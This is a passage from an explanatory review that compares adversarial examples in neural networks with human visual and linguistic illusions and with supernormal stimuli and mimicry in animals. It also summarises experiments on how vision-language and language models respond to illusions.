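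For the same reason, they do not accept the 2018 experiment with hurried viewers. It used related pairs such as cats and dogs, and people were right only about 75% of the time to begin with. The pictures also spanned about 14 degrees of the visual field, so much of each one fell outside the area of sharp vision.

Requiring an attack to work on any picture is a fair test of whether people share the weakness of networks, but it is too strict a test of whether people are safe. An attacker who could make people mistake a husky for a wolf, but never a banana for a crocodile, would not refute the conjecture and could still do harm.

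They believe the conjecture mainly because people rely heavily on shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot change an object's outline much. This is plausible, but it assumes that the brain's estimate of the outline is as stable as the outline itself, which the two sides dispute.

None of the experiments described so far meets all the conditions of the test. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment with robustified networks comes close in procedure, since it showed pictures about six degrees wide for 200 milliseconds in the centre of the screen, but its perturbations were much too large. The study of paired pictures used small enough perturbations but asked people which of two pictures of omelettes looked more like a cat.

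### The experiments on one scale

A 224 × 224 pixel picture with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by at most 0.01, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is at most 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Dividing an ℓ2 norm by √150,528 (about 388) gives the root-mean-square change per value. The table converts the main results to pictures of this size.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | Root-mean-square change | Result |
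|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes shown to human viewers | 1 | 0.003 | 51% accuracy in detecting them (50% is guessing) |
| Attacks on single sites in monkey IT | 2.5 to 4 | 0.006 to 0.010 | Least preferred pictures drove a site as strongly as its favourite category |
| Paired pictures, smallest budget | At most 3.0 | At most 0.008 | People's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time |
| Limit of the crocodile conjecture | At most 3.9 | At most 0.01 | Untested |
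| Robustified guide, small effect | About 9 | 0.02 | 10% of reports named the prescribed class |
| Robustified guide, large effect | 30 | 0.08 | About 90% of reports left the original class, and 60% named the prescribed one |
| Hurried viewers in 2018 | At most 48.7 | At most 0.125 | Error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points |
| Two unrelated photographs | About 130 | 0.34 | Different pictures |

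The perturbations that changed most human reports were almost eight times the conjecture's size limit, so they don't refute it. Gaziv and colleagues first saw a targeted effect of 10% at a norm of 9, which is still more than twice the limit. But these figures are only upper bounds on how much change people can withstand. Gaziv and colleagues note that their guide models still differ measurably from people, so models that match people better must be possible.

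The result with paired pictures is the only human one within the conjecture's limit of 0.01. That limit allows changes of two whole steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, which is the smallest budget in that study. But a two-point shift in a forced comparison is a much smaller effect than making someone see a crocodile.

The monkey neurons responded strongly at ℓ2 norms close to 3.9, but an ℓ2 limit is more permissive than the conjecture's ℓ∞ limit. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 3.9 could, for example, alter 1% of the values by 0.1 each, enough to draw a faint outline, while under the conjecture no value can change by more than 0.01.

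The hidden-vulnerability hypothesis has been largely right at a norm of 30, though many of the altered pictures may really show something new. At the conjecture's limit of two brightness steps, people currently seem more likely to be robust than vulnerable when the two categories are as different as bananas and crocodiles. The perturbations that steer people's answers towards a target seem to work by adding recognisable parts of it, and such a small change leaves little room for that. This judgement rests on one family of guide models, and a guide refitted to human answers could overturn it.

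### Which obstacles protect people

Brains are also noisy, constantly moving and changing, and different from one another. Each of these properties might protect people or might only get in the way of experimenters. A property that protects people would still hinder an attacker who had a complete working model of someone's visual system.

Noise in the brain makes a person's answers vary, so experimenters need more trials to detect an effect. But the imagined attacker could simulate the noise and choose a perturbation that works on average. In 2018, researchers broke several network defences, including one that added randomness to the network's processing. Noise may still protect people indirectly, through learning. Ford and colleagues found that training networks on noisy pictures moved their errors further from clean pictures, although adversarial training did this more effectively.

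Eye movements are a better candidate. A pattern fitted to one fixation may fail on the next, so the attacker would need either a new pattern for each fixation or one that works for many gaze positions, which would probably have to change the image more. The test that Wichmann and Geirhos propose would not measure this protection, because its 200-millisecond exposure allows only a single fixation.

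Adaptation, the change in a neuron's response after repeated stimulation, mostly complicates measurement and barely hinders an attack that has to work only once. Guo and colleagues showed the clean and altered versions of a picture about 25 minutes apart on average, so that the response to one would not distort the response to the other. Their attacks also worked the day after they fitted the model, so slow changes in the brain did not cancel the effect.

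Differences between people protect groups more than individuals. A picture fitted to one viewer may fail on others, which limits what an attacker can achieve by broadcasting a single image, but it does not protect the viewer it was made for. Gaziv and colleagues leave open how many of the shortcuts they found are common to everyone, but at a norm of 30 many must be widely shared, because the pictures were not fitted to any particular participant.

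Finally, nobody can show two pictures to a brain in exactly the same state. An experimenter can run the original and altered pictures through a network with the same parameters and attribute any difference in output to the perturbation. For people, experimenters have to compare averages over many trials, which can miss a perturbation that works only in a particular state of attention or expectation. Such a perturbation would succeed only occasionally, unless the attacker could detect or induce that state.

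## Visual and linguistic illusions

Most of the attacks on human vision described so far began with a guide model, but a person can draw an illusion without one, using a pencil and a ruler. In the Müller-Lyer figure, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line with the arrowheads reversed. Sentences can mislead people too. In the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, people hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" and answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

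An illusion is a systematic error of perception or comprehension that a known kind of stimulus produces in most people. Wichmann and Geirhos note that scientists dispute the exact definition of a visual illusion, but that definitions usually involve a mismatch between what people perceive and what is there.

### Illusions and adversarial examples compared

| | Adversarial example for an ordinary network | Müller-Lyer figure | Moses question |
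|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Small by a stated norm | Fins in plain view | One word |
| Starting input | Almost any photograph | Any line, but not any picture | Any question containing a detail with a close substitute |
| Choice of error | Any label | Longer or shorter | Only the answer to the original question |
| Search | A new computation for each input | None, once the recipe is known | None, apart from choosing the substitute |
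| Effect of knowing the trick | None, unless someone retrains the network | The lines still look unequal after measurement | Protects against this question, less so against the next one |

The fins of the Müller-Lyer figure are a large change by the usual measures of perturbation size. Adding eight black strokes of 40 pixels each to two lines on a white page changes 960 color values, three per pixel, by the full range of 1. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √960, or about 31. This ℓ2 norm is close to that of the perturbations that made most viewers report a different object, but those perturbations did not have to change any value by nearly as much.

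Illusions are general only within a narrow class of inputs. The fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion can distort the apparent length of any line, but they cannot make a banana look like a crocodile, which is why Wichmann and Geirhos do not count known illusions as adversarial examples. The designer can choose whether the line looks longer or shorter by reversing the fins. Questions that produce the Moses illusion follow a similar recipe, and *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) uses 54 of them, including one that calls Snoopy a cat.

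The two illusions are also opposite kinds of error. The fins change people's answer without changing the lengths of the lines, which is a sensitivity error in the terms of Tramèr and colleagues. People make an invariance error when they still answer "two" after Noah is replaced with Moses, because the correct answer is now "it wasn't Moses". Both illusions are adversarial examples in the broad sense if someone designs them to mislead. Neither fits the narrower definition, because the fins are a large change and the substitution alters the correct answer.

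### How three visual illusions may arise

One well-known explanation of the Müller-Lyer figure is that the fins look like the corners of rooms and buildings. Reversed arrowheads resemble a far corner seen from inside a room, and ordinary ones resemble the near edge of a building. If two lines cast images of equal length on the retina, the more distant one must be longer, so the visual system makes the line that seems farther away look longer. Another explanation, which doesn't involve depth, is that the brain locates the ends of each line imprecisely and the fins shift its estimate inwards or outwards. Both effects could contribute to the illusion.

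In brightness contrast, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Neurons early in the visual system respond mainly to differences between neighbouring areas, so the same grey produces a different response on each background. This explains a simple version of the illusion without any assumptions about the scene.

In the rotating snakes illusion, printed rings of repeating black, blue, white and yellow segments seem to turn. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) models it with standard motion detectors, which compare the light at one point with a slightly delayed signal from a neighbouring point. When the picture appears or the eyes jump, many detectors respond at once. Their outputs could cancel if the brain simply added them, but if strong outputs level off first, an asymmetric pattern can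 leave a net signal in one direction. The model has no adjustable parameters and also predicts the weak reversed motion that people see at certain brightness values. It is the fifth model of this illusion, so the mechanism is not settled.

### Inferring the likeliest scene

A more general account treats perception as inference. Different scenes can send the same light to the eye, so the visual system infers the one that past experience makes most probable. The checker shadow illusion, for example, uses a picture of a chequerboard partly in the shadow of a cylinder. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are printed in the same grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

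The light from a surface equals the illumination multiplied by the reflectance, the share of light that the surface reflects. Suppose that surfaces are either light grey (reflectance 0.4) or dark grey (0.2), equally often and regardless of the lighting, and that the illumination is 100 units in full light and 50 in shadow. A square that sends 20 units to the eye must be light grey in shadow (0.4 × 50) or dark grey in full light (0.2 × 100), since the other two combinations give 40 and 10. Bayes' rule then gives

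P(light grey | 20 units) = P(light grey) · P(shadow) / [P(light grey) · P(shadow) + P(dark grey) · P(full light)].

If the surroundings make it 90% likely that the first square is in shadow, the result is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If they make it only 10% likely that the second square is in shadow, the result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1.

| | Probability of shadow | Probability of light grey | Average estimate of reflectance |
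|---|---|---|---|
| Square inside the shadow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Square outside the shadow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Either square without cues to the lighting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Viewers thus make very different estimates from identical light, and the difference disappears without the cues. On a real chequerboard, these estimates would be sensible guesses about the paint. They are wrong only if the question is whether the two areas of the printed picture match.

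The account can explain almost any illusion after the fact if theorists may choose the prior probabilities freely, but its predictions become testable when the priors come from measurements of real scenes. Wichmann and Geirhos mention the account as an example of scientists turning a statistical tool into a theory of the mind. They also point to a network that learned to represent gloss from images alone, without built-in prior knowledge. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a related view in which illusions are by-products of adapting to the statistics of natural images, and the brain need not calculate probabilities.

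Both views resemble Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, since the shadow is also a usually reliable cue that misleads in one particular picture. However, people can see the shadow, whereas the features Ilyas and colleagues described mean nothing to people.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

If illusions come from adapting to ordinary scenes, networks trained on ordinary scenes might show them too. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs or to correct for the colour of the lighting. The networks reproduced human responses to illusions, to an extent that depended on their architecture and the size of the pattern. In a 2019 follow-up, the team confirmed that brightness and colour illusions deceive such networks, but a closer analysis,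 modelled on experiments with people, suggested that the networks' illusions might differ considerably in nature from human ones.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, found a more surprising match. They trained PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to a theme park wore on their caps. They gave it 20 identical copies of a still picture of the rotating snakes and measured the motion between the next two frames it predicted. The ring turned in the direction people see, as did each ring in a picture of four. For similar rings that look still to people, the network predicted almost no rotation. The effect appeared only after roughly 400,000 training frames, long after the network could predict the motion of a real propeller.

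Nobody had trained PredNet to see illusions, so the result supports the idea that predicting ordinary motion can produce this error. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a later test on 1,500 images, such networks clearly separated a group of motion illusions from other pictures. But *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) shows that the original network predicts no rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, although people see it turn. Training new networks on greyscale video did not change this. The network therefore makes the human error on the coloured picture, but probably for a partly different reason.

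### Seeing an illusion or remembering it

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are harder to test. Their training data contain famous illusions along with explanations of them, so a human-like answer may only repeat what people have written about them. The four models tested in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) mostly did not give human-like answers.

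*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten famous illusions, altered versions of them and simple control pictures. The altered versions resemble the illusions but show exactly what they appear to show. In one, the two Müller-Lyer lines really do have very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini did best at recognising the real illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the altered pictures and even in some of the controls. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in all or nearly all of the altered pictures. A person might make the same mistake at a glance but would correct it on a second look.

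In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 15 newer models and 27 illusions. They altered each picture in graded steps to reverse the correct answer, for example by making two equal circles unequal. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" GPT-5 scored 92% on the classic figures but 4% on the altered ones. Because the model gave the textbook answer whether or not it was true, its high score on the classic figures is little evidence that it resists illusions.

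Memory does not explain all of GPT-5's failures. When Sun and colleagues removed the parts of the pictures that cause the illusion, the model still scored 97% on the unaltered shapes but only 52% on the altered ones. It also did worse on these shapes as the alteration grew stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. In a separate test on size illusions, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its score on the altered pictures by 64 percentage points and lowered its score on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the model can see the differences when it is not relying on memory, but a model that simply answered "different" more often would produce the same pattern.

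The causes also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% on the classic figures and 51% on the altered ones, so its results showed no sign of a bias toward the textbook answer.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with their reasoning mode on and off. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. In some he removed the misleading elements, and in others he reversed them, which made the illusion in two-sided figures favour the other side. He asked about each picture in eight ways, including a neutral question, one that first stated a false fact and one that first stated the true answer.

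When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku did so 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When he stated the truth and then asked which line looked longer, between 71% and 89% of answers were illusory. That question's wording ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invites an answer other than "same", so he also counted how often the models picked the illusory side when they named one. Sonnet with reasoning did so 85% of the time, and Haiku without reasoning only 55%, close to chance.

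Sonnet's answers followed the fins when they were reversed, so it was not simply favouring one position. On pictures without the misleading elements, it detected real differences of 10% nearly every time. But remembered descriptions still influenced the answers. Both models reported a triangle in at least 90% of the Kanizsa control pictures, in which the shapes were turned outwards so that people would see no triangle. For two patterns that normally seem to move, they reported motion in at least 94% of the controls.

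The models of late 2026 therefore still report some illusions where none is present, although their answers about other figures depend on the picture. Like people, they separate what is true from how something looks, but Watanabe acknowledges that they may have learned how people describe such figures. He did not test human observers or models from other developers. Two less controlled benchmarks from the same year also show weaknesses. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) covers more than 20 models, and *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses illusions from real-world images to test perception and reasoning together.

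### Sentences that people misread

In language, the error can concern meaning, grammar or only the first reading of a sentence:

- **Comparative illusion.** "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. The first half counts people, and the second half offers no number of people to compare with them.
- **Depth-charge illusion.** People overwhelmingly take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that we should ignore none. Taken literally, it says that we should ignore them all.
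- **Agreement error.** In "The key to the cabinets are on the shelf", the nearby plural "cabinets" makes the wrong verb easy to miss.
- **Garden-path sentence.** In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" for the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence is grammatical and concerns a horse that someone raced past the barn.

Of these examples, the garden-path sentence is the only one in which readers usually notice the error. They can correct it with more time, much as viewers in the 2018 image experiment usually answered correctly when they could look for longer.

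The shallow-processing account holds that people build a representation that is only good enough for the task at hand. Moses fits the ark question roughly, as another Old Testament figure with a story about water, so a superficial check lets him through. With Nixon in his place, the illusion disappears. The noisy-channel account instead assumes that listeners expect slips and try to recover what the speaker meant:

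P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(heard | intended).

Bayes' rule applies here too, with the intended sentence in place of the scene. A sensible sentence that differs from the heard one by a small slip has both a high prior and a high likelihood. For the comparative illusion, a likely candidate is "People have been to Russia more times than I have", which makes sense only for events that can happen repeatedly. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) reviews human experiments and notes that people find comparative illusion sentences more acceptable when the events are repeatable.

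Under the noisy-channel account, these answers may not be mistakes, since someone who answers "two" may have understood what the speaker wanted to know. But people miss the substitution even when the experimenter has warned them that some questions contain errors and asked them to report these. In that task, "two" is wrong even if the person correctly guessed the intended question.

### The same sentences in language models

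A language model assigns a probability to each word, so researchers can test it without asking it questions. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Zhang and colleagues used surprisal and perplexity, which reflects the average surprisal over a whole sentence, to test four models on 32 sets of sentences per illusion. Each set contained the illusion, an acceptable sentence and a clearly unacceptable one. If an illusion affects a model as it affects people, the illusory sentence should score lower on these measures than the unacceptable one.

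Their third illusion involved the word "ever", which needs a negative word governing it. In "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", the word "no" comes before "ever" but governs only the clause about the villager.

| Illusion | Effect in people | Models tricked, by surprisal at a key word | Models tricked, by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Strong | None | BERT, RoBERTa |
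| Depth-charge | Strong | RoBERTa, GPT-3 | None |
| Misplaced "no" before "ever" | Only when people judge quickly or read word by word | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-3 | None |

The models were thus most susceptible to the illusion that people overcome with more time. They also made errors that people do not. The illusion does not work on people when "never" replaces "no", but "never" still lowered the surprisal of "ever" in all four models.

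A model that resists an illusion has not necessarily understood the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues changed the ending of the depth-charge sentences to forms such as "too trivial to not be ignored", the models assigned higher probabilities to the implausible versions than to the plausible ones. Probabilities are also an indirect measure of comprehension. Zhang's models received no instructions or example sentences, whereas in Lampinen's tests a few examples were enough for Chinchilla to make fewer agreement errors than people.

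Language models' surprisal rises at the points in garden-path sentences where readers get stuck. However, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review, the rise is too small to explain how much difficulty people have.

Questions like the one about Moses test a model's answers directly. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used examples such as "Which famous artist designed the famous church, la Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?" The church is in Barcelona. A late version of GPT-3, which Zhang and colleagues also used, accepted the false detail and gave the expected answer 72% of the time. The model was thus fooled much like people are, even though the comparative illusion had not fooled it by either measure.

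All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. A newer study of a related problem, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), suggests that models after GPT-3 still accept false background assumptions, but it does not use the classic illusions. A model might handle the Moses question well simply because the example is famous, so a good test would need new sentences, just as a test of visual illusions would need new pictures.

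### Sentence pairs computed to divide models

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for sentences on which language models fail. An attack on text cannot use an invisible perturbation, because readers can see every changed letter, and replacing a word may change the correct answer. The researchers avoided this problem by searching for pairs of sentences where two models disagree about which sentence is more likely. At least one model must be wrong about each pair, and people can decide which.

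The search started from an ordinary eight-word sentence and replaced words to make it as improbable as possible under one model while keeping it at least as probable as before under the other. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability and ELECTRA did not. With the models' roles reversed, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

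One hundred native English speakers chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, all nine models, including one that only counts how often two words occur together, predicted people's choices about equally well. On the computed pairs, the three weakest models did far worse than chance, and only GPT-2 predicted people's choices almost as well as people predict one another's.

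GPT-2 also made clear errors. It assigned a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. When people chose between a natural sentence and a version altered so that a model assigned it at least as high a probability, they systematically preferred the natural one. Every model did worse than chance at predicting these choices.

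These sentences are closer to adversarial examples than the classic linguistic illusions are, because the researchers computed them from arbitrary starting sentences to exploit one model's errors. But the search treats people's choices as correct, so it can reveal only the models' errors. An equivalent attack on people would use a model of human judgments to search for new sentences that people accept but that careful analysis shows to be wrong. GPT-2 would have been a poor guide for this search, since it favoured word strings that people immediately rejected.

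## Supernormal stimuli and mimicry in animals

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, though the rod looks nothing like a gull's head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, meaning an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural one.

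Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that innate responses depend on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. Male sticklebacks, small fish with red bellies, attacked crude models that were red underneath far more than realistic ones without red. Male robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. These attacks resemble the invariance errors that Tramèr and colleagues studied in neural networks, because the response stays the same even though nearly everything about the rival has changed.

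Animals fooled by models or mimics can often perceive the features they ignore. Male grayling butterflies chase paper models of any colour as if the models were females, but they prefer yellow and blue when looking for flowers. A failure to discriminate in one kind of behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an animal's senses can't detect the difference.

Exaggerating a feature of an egg can strengthen a gull's response to it, but changing its shape can weaken the response. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about 200 artificial eggs and replaced real eggs with them in a gull colony. Larger eggs could be more attractive than normal ones, and gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones, although brown is closer to their usual colour. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* repeats a story that birds prefer to sit on a gigantic cubical egg, but according to the University of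 Groningen, Baerends found that square eggs were unpopular.

### Re-testing the gull experiments

Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate found discrepancies between Tinbergen's original data sheets and his best-known published results on the red spot. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a bill with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Tinbergen blamed the design of his experiment, because he had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and later adjusted the figures.

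In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment with replicas of the models. Red again did not come first when chicks saw it more often than the other models, because they lost interest in it. When every model appeared equally often, red came first. Tinbergen's correction was roughly right, although he never ran the experiment needed to justify it.

In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the striped rod on a related species. In one experiment, she added the rod's features one at a time to a model of an adult's head.

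| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Head with more red | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5. Tinbergen had described this kind of addition in other animals. If features contribute independently, an experimenter can build a very strong stimulus by improving each one, even if the combination never occurs in nature.

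The effect was less clear in another series, where the rod received 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, which is not a reliable difference. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a maximum response once a stimulus has enough of the rod's features, but this does not explain why the ordinary head also scored high. Exaggeration also had limits, since chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick.

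Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below. Ross-Smith found that a model seen from that angle did no better than an ordinary one. She found some evidence that the rod's stripes, colour and thinness match foods such as segmented worms, but she could not rule out that the chicks' response is an accidental by-product of their nervous system.

### How training can shift the strongest response

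Learning can produce a similar preference for stimuli an animal has never encountered. An animal trained to respond to one colour also responds, less strongly, to similar colours. In 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. The birds then pecked most at about 540 nm, and this shift away from the unrewarded wavelength is called peak shift.

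The standard explanation, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* also uses, combines two overlapping curves. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded wavelength, and non-reward or punishment creates a tendency to hold back that is strongest at the other. Suppose both curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 20 nm. The first has a height of 100 at 550 nm, and the second a height of 70 at 560 nm. The net response at wavelength x is

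R(x) = 100 · exp(−(x − 550)² / 800) − 70 · exp(−(x − 560)² / 800).

| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 60.7 | 22.7 | 37.9 |
| 540 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| 550 | 100.0 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| 560 | 88.2 | 70.0 | 18.2 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nm weakens the first tendency less than the second, so the net response rises. The account also predicts that the shift will disappear if unrewarded stimuli lie at equal distances on both sides of the rewarded one. *When time matters* describes this prediction and supports it with earlier work on people. But subtraction alone cannot explain why pigeons trained on two lights often peck faster than pigeons trained only on the rewarded one.

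At 550 nm, R increases towards shorter wavelengths, so an experimenter who follows the slope reaches the peak. An attack on a network also follows a slope, but it changes thousands of pixel values at once, whereas peak shift happens along one dimension, usually one the animal can clearly perceive. The stronger response in peak shift is also not necessarily an error. In Hanson's test, 540 nm was not a wrong colour to peck, whereas a gull chick that pecks at a rod gets no food.

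Biologists disagree about whether peak shift and supernormal responses are the same phenomenon. Gull chicks respond to the rod without training. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* reports that newly hatched domestic chicks also spontaneously approach red and large objects. Natural selection may take the place of training in these cases. Ross-Smith cites simple neural-network models that respond most strongly to stimuli outside the range they evolved to recognise, much as computed images can drive neurons beyond their natural range.

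### Mimicry as an attack by natural selection

Some species depend on deceiving others. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs and young. If hosts throw out eggs that look unlike their own, the cuckoos that laid them leave fewer descendants, so over generations cuckoo eggs match the hosts' eggs better on average. This works like a black-box attack by repeated queries. Random variation among cuckoo eggs produces the candidates, and the hosts' responses select among them.

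Mimicry has no designer, so it falls just outside the definition of an adversarial example. In other respects, it is a clearer case than most altered photographs, because which species laid an egg does not depend on what any bird or person thinks. Hosts that recognise cuckoo eggs raise more of their own young, so selection puts the host population through something like adversarial training while also improving the cuckoos' mimicry.

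The flowers of bee orchids (genus *Ophrys*) imitate the scent, and to some extent the look and feel, of a female bee or wasp. A male that tries to mate with a flower picks up pollen and may carry it to the next. The resemblance can look crude to people because the males are attracted largely by scent. A mimic only has to match the cues its target uses, just as an adversarial perturbation only has to change the features a network uses.

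Cuckoo chicks may also exploit the responses that make parents feed their young. Ross-Smith cites evidence that their large, colourful mouths and intense begging calls stimulate hosts more than the hosts' own chicks do, but also cites a study with contrary evidence. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitise. The calls did not make the parents feed their young more often, and males fed them less. A signal that works on a cuckoo's usual hosts may therefore not transfer to another species.

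Hosts can make imitation harder by laying eggs that differ from their neighbours'. If each female's eggs share a distinctive pattern, a cuckoo egg that matches one clutch will stand out in another. Parrotbills, small Asian songbirds, lay white, pale blue or blue eggs, so no single cuckoo egg colour suits every nest. *Coevolution in Action* reports that parrotbills accepted most foreign eggs below a certain colour contrast with their own and rejected most above it.

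Hosts' rules for rejecting eggs can still let some mismatched eggs through. *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* reports that American robins rejected 78% of eggs browner than their own but only 0.4% of those that were more blue-green. Blackbirds rejected 87% and 66%, respectively. The direction of the colour difference predicted these choices better than its size did, so hosts could accept a parasite's egg that differs greatly from their own if it differs in the right direction. The rule did not predict either species' responses to artificial colours outside the natural range, so experiments with brightly painted eggs may be a poor guide to how hosts respond to real ones.

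### When accepting some foreign eggs is the best policy

A host bird that rejected every slightly unusual egg would catch more cuckoo eggs but also throw out more of its own. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions based on uncertain evidence, gives the best compromise.

Suppose that a bird judges each egg by its difference, x, from a remembered average. Its own eggs vary around 0 and cuckoo eggs around 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Cuckoos visit one nest in ten and replace one of the five eggs, so one egg in 50 is foreign. Keeping a cuckoo egg costs the host its four remaining young, while discarding one of its own costs one. If the costs of separate mistakes simply add up, the host should reject an egg when

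P(x | cuckoo) / P(x | own) > (49/1) × (1/4) = 12.25.

For these two distributions, the left side equals exp(2x − 2), so the best threshold is x = (2 + ln 12.25)/2, or about 2.25.

| Reject eggs above | Cuckoo eggs rejected | Own eggs rejected | Young lost to mistakes in ten nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 |
| 2.25 | 40% | 1.2% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| Never reject | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |

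The best policy accepts 60% of cuckoo eggs. The strictest policy in the table rejects most of them but loses more than twice as many young as never rejecting any eggs. Adversarial training similarly lowers accuracy on clean images.

The best threshold depends on how common parasitism is and how much cuckoo eggs differ from the host's. If cuckoos visited half of the nests, the best threshold would fall to about 1.4, and the host would accept only 28% of cuckoo eggs. If parasitism stayed at one nest in ten but better mimicry halved the average difference to 1, the host would do best to accept about 98% of cuckoo eggs. If more distinctive host eggs instead raised the difference to 3, that figure would fall to about 25%.

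These numbers are invented, but experiments support some of the model's predictions. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, grey bushchats, small Asian songbirds, mostly accepted artificial blue eggs that matched their own poorly. When researchers first simulated parasitism with a very different egg, most bushchats rejected the blue ones. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that reed warblers accepted every egg from another reed warbler, even before they had laid any of their own. They could have accepted these eggs because discarding one of their own would be a serious loss, or because the foreign eggs happened to match a remembered or innate template.

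A host that accepts a foreign egg also has not necessarily been fooled by it. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, note that a host may keep an egg it has recognised as foreign if parasitism is rare or removing the egg is risky. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* treats touching an egg as a sign of recognition, and in nearly 18% of the nests where the birds touched the experimental eggs, they did not remove them. Touching is an indirect measure of recognition, but acceptance rates probably overstate how well mimicry deceives hosts.

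### Traps that nobody set

Animals can also make serious mistakes without any attacker. Males of an Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, whose colour, shine and dimpled surface resemble those of a very large female. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, but dry asphalt and glass can reflect such light too, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on them.

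Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to lead to good choices now leads to harmful ones because the environment has changed. The beetle's rule probably worked well until people left shiny brown objects in its habitat. Networks can fail for a similar reason when their inputs differ from their training data. Such inputs can occur without anyone searching for them, but someone who noticed the weakness could exploit it. Some predators use lures in this way. Juvenile rockfish strongly attacked the fluorescent lures of the jellyfish *Olindias formosus*, which the researchers consider consistent with a supernormal response.

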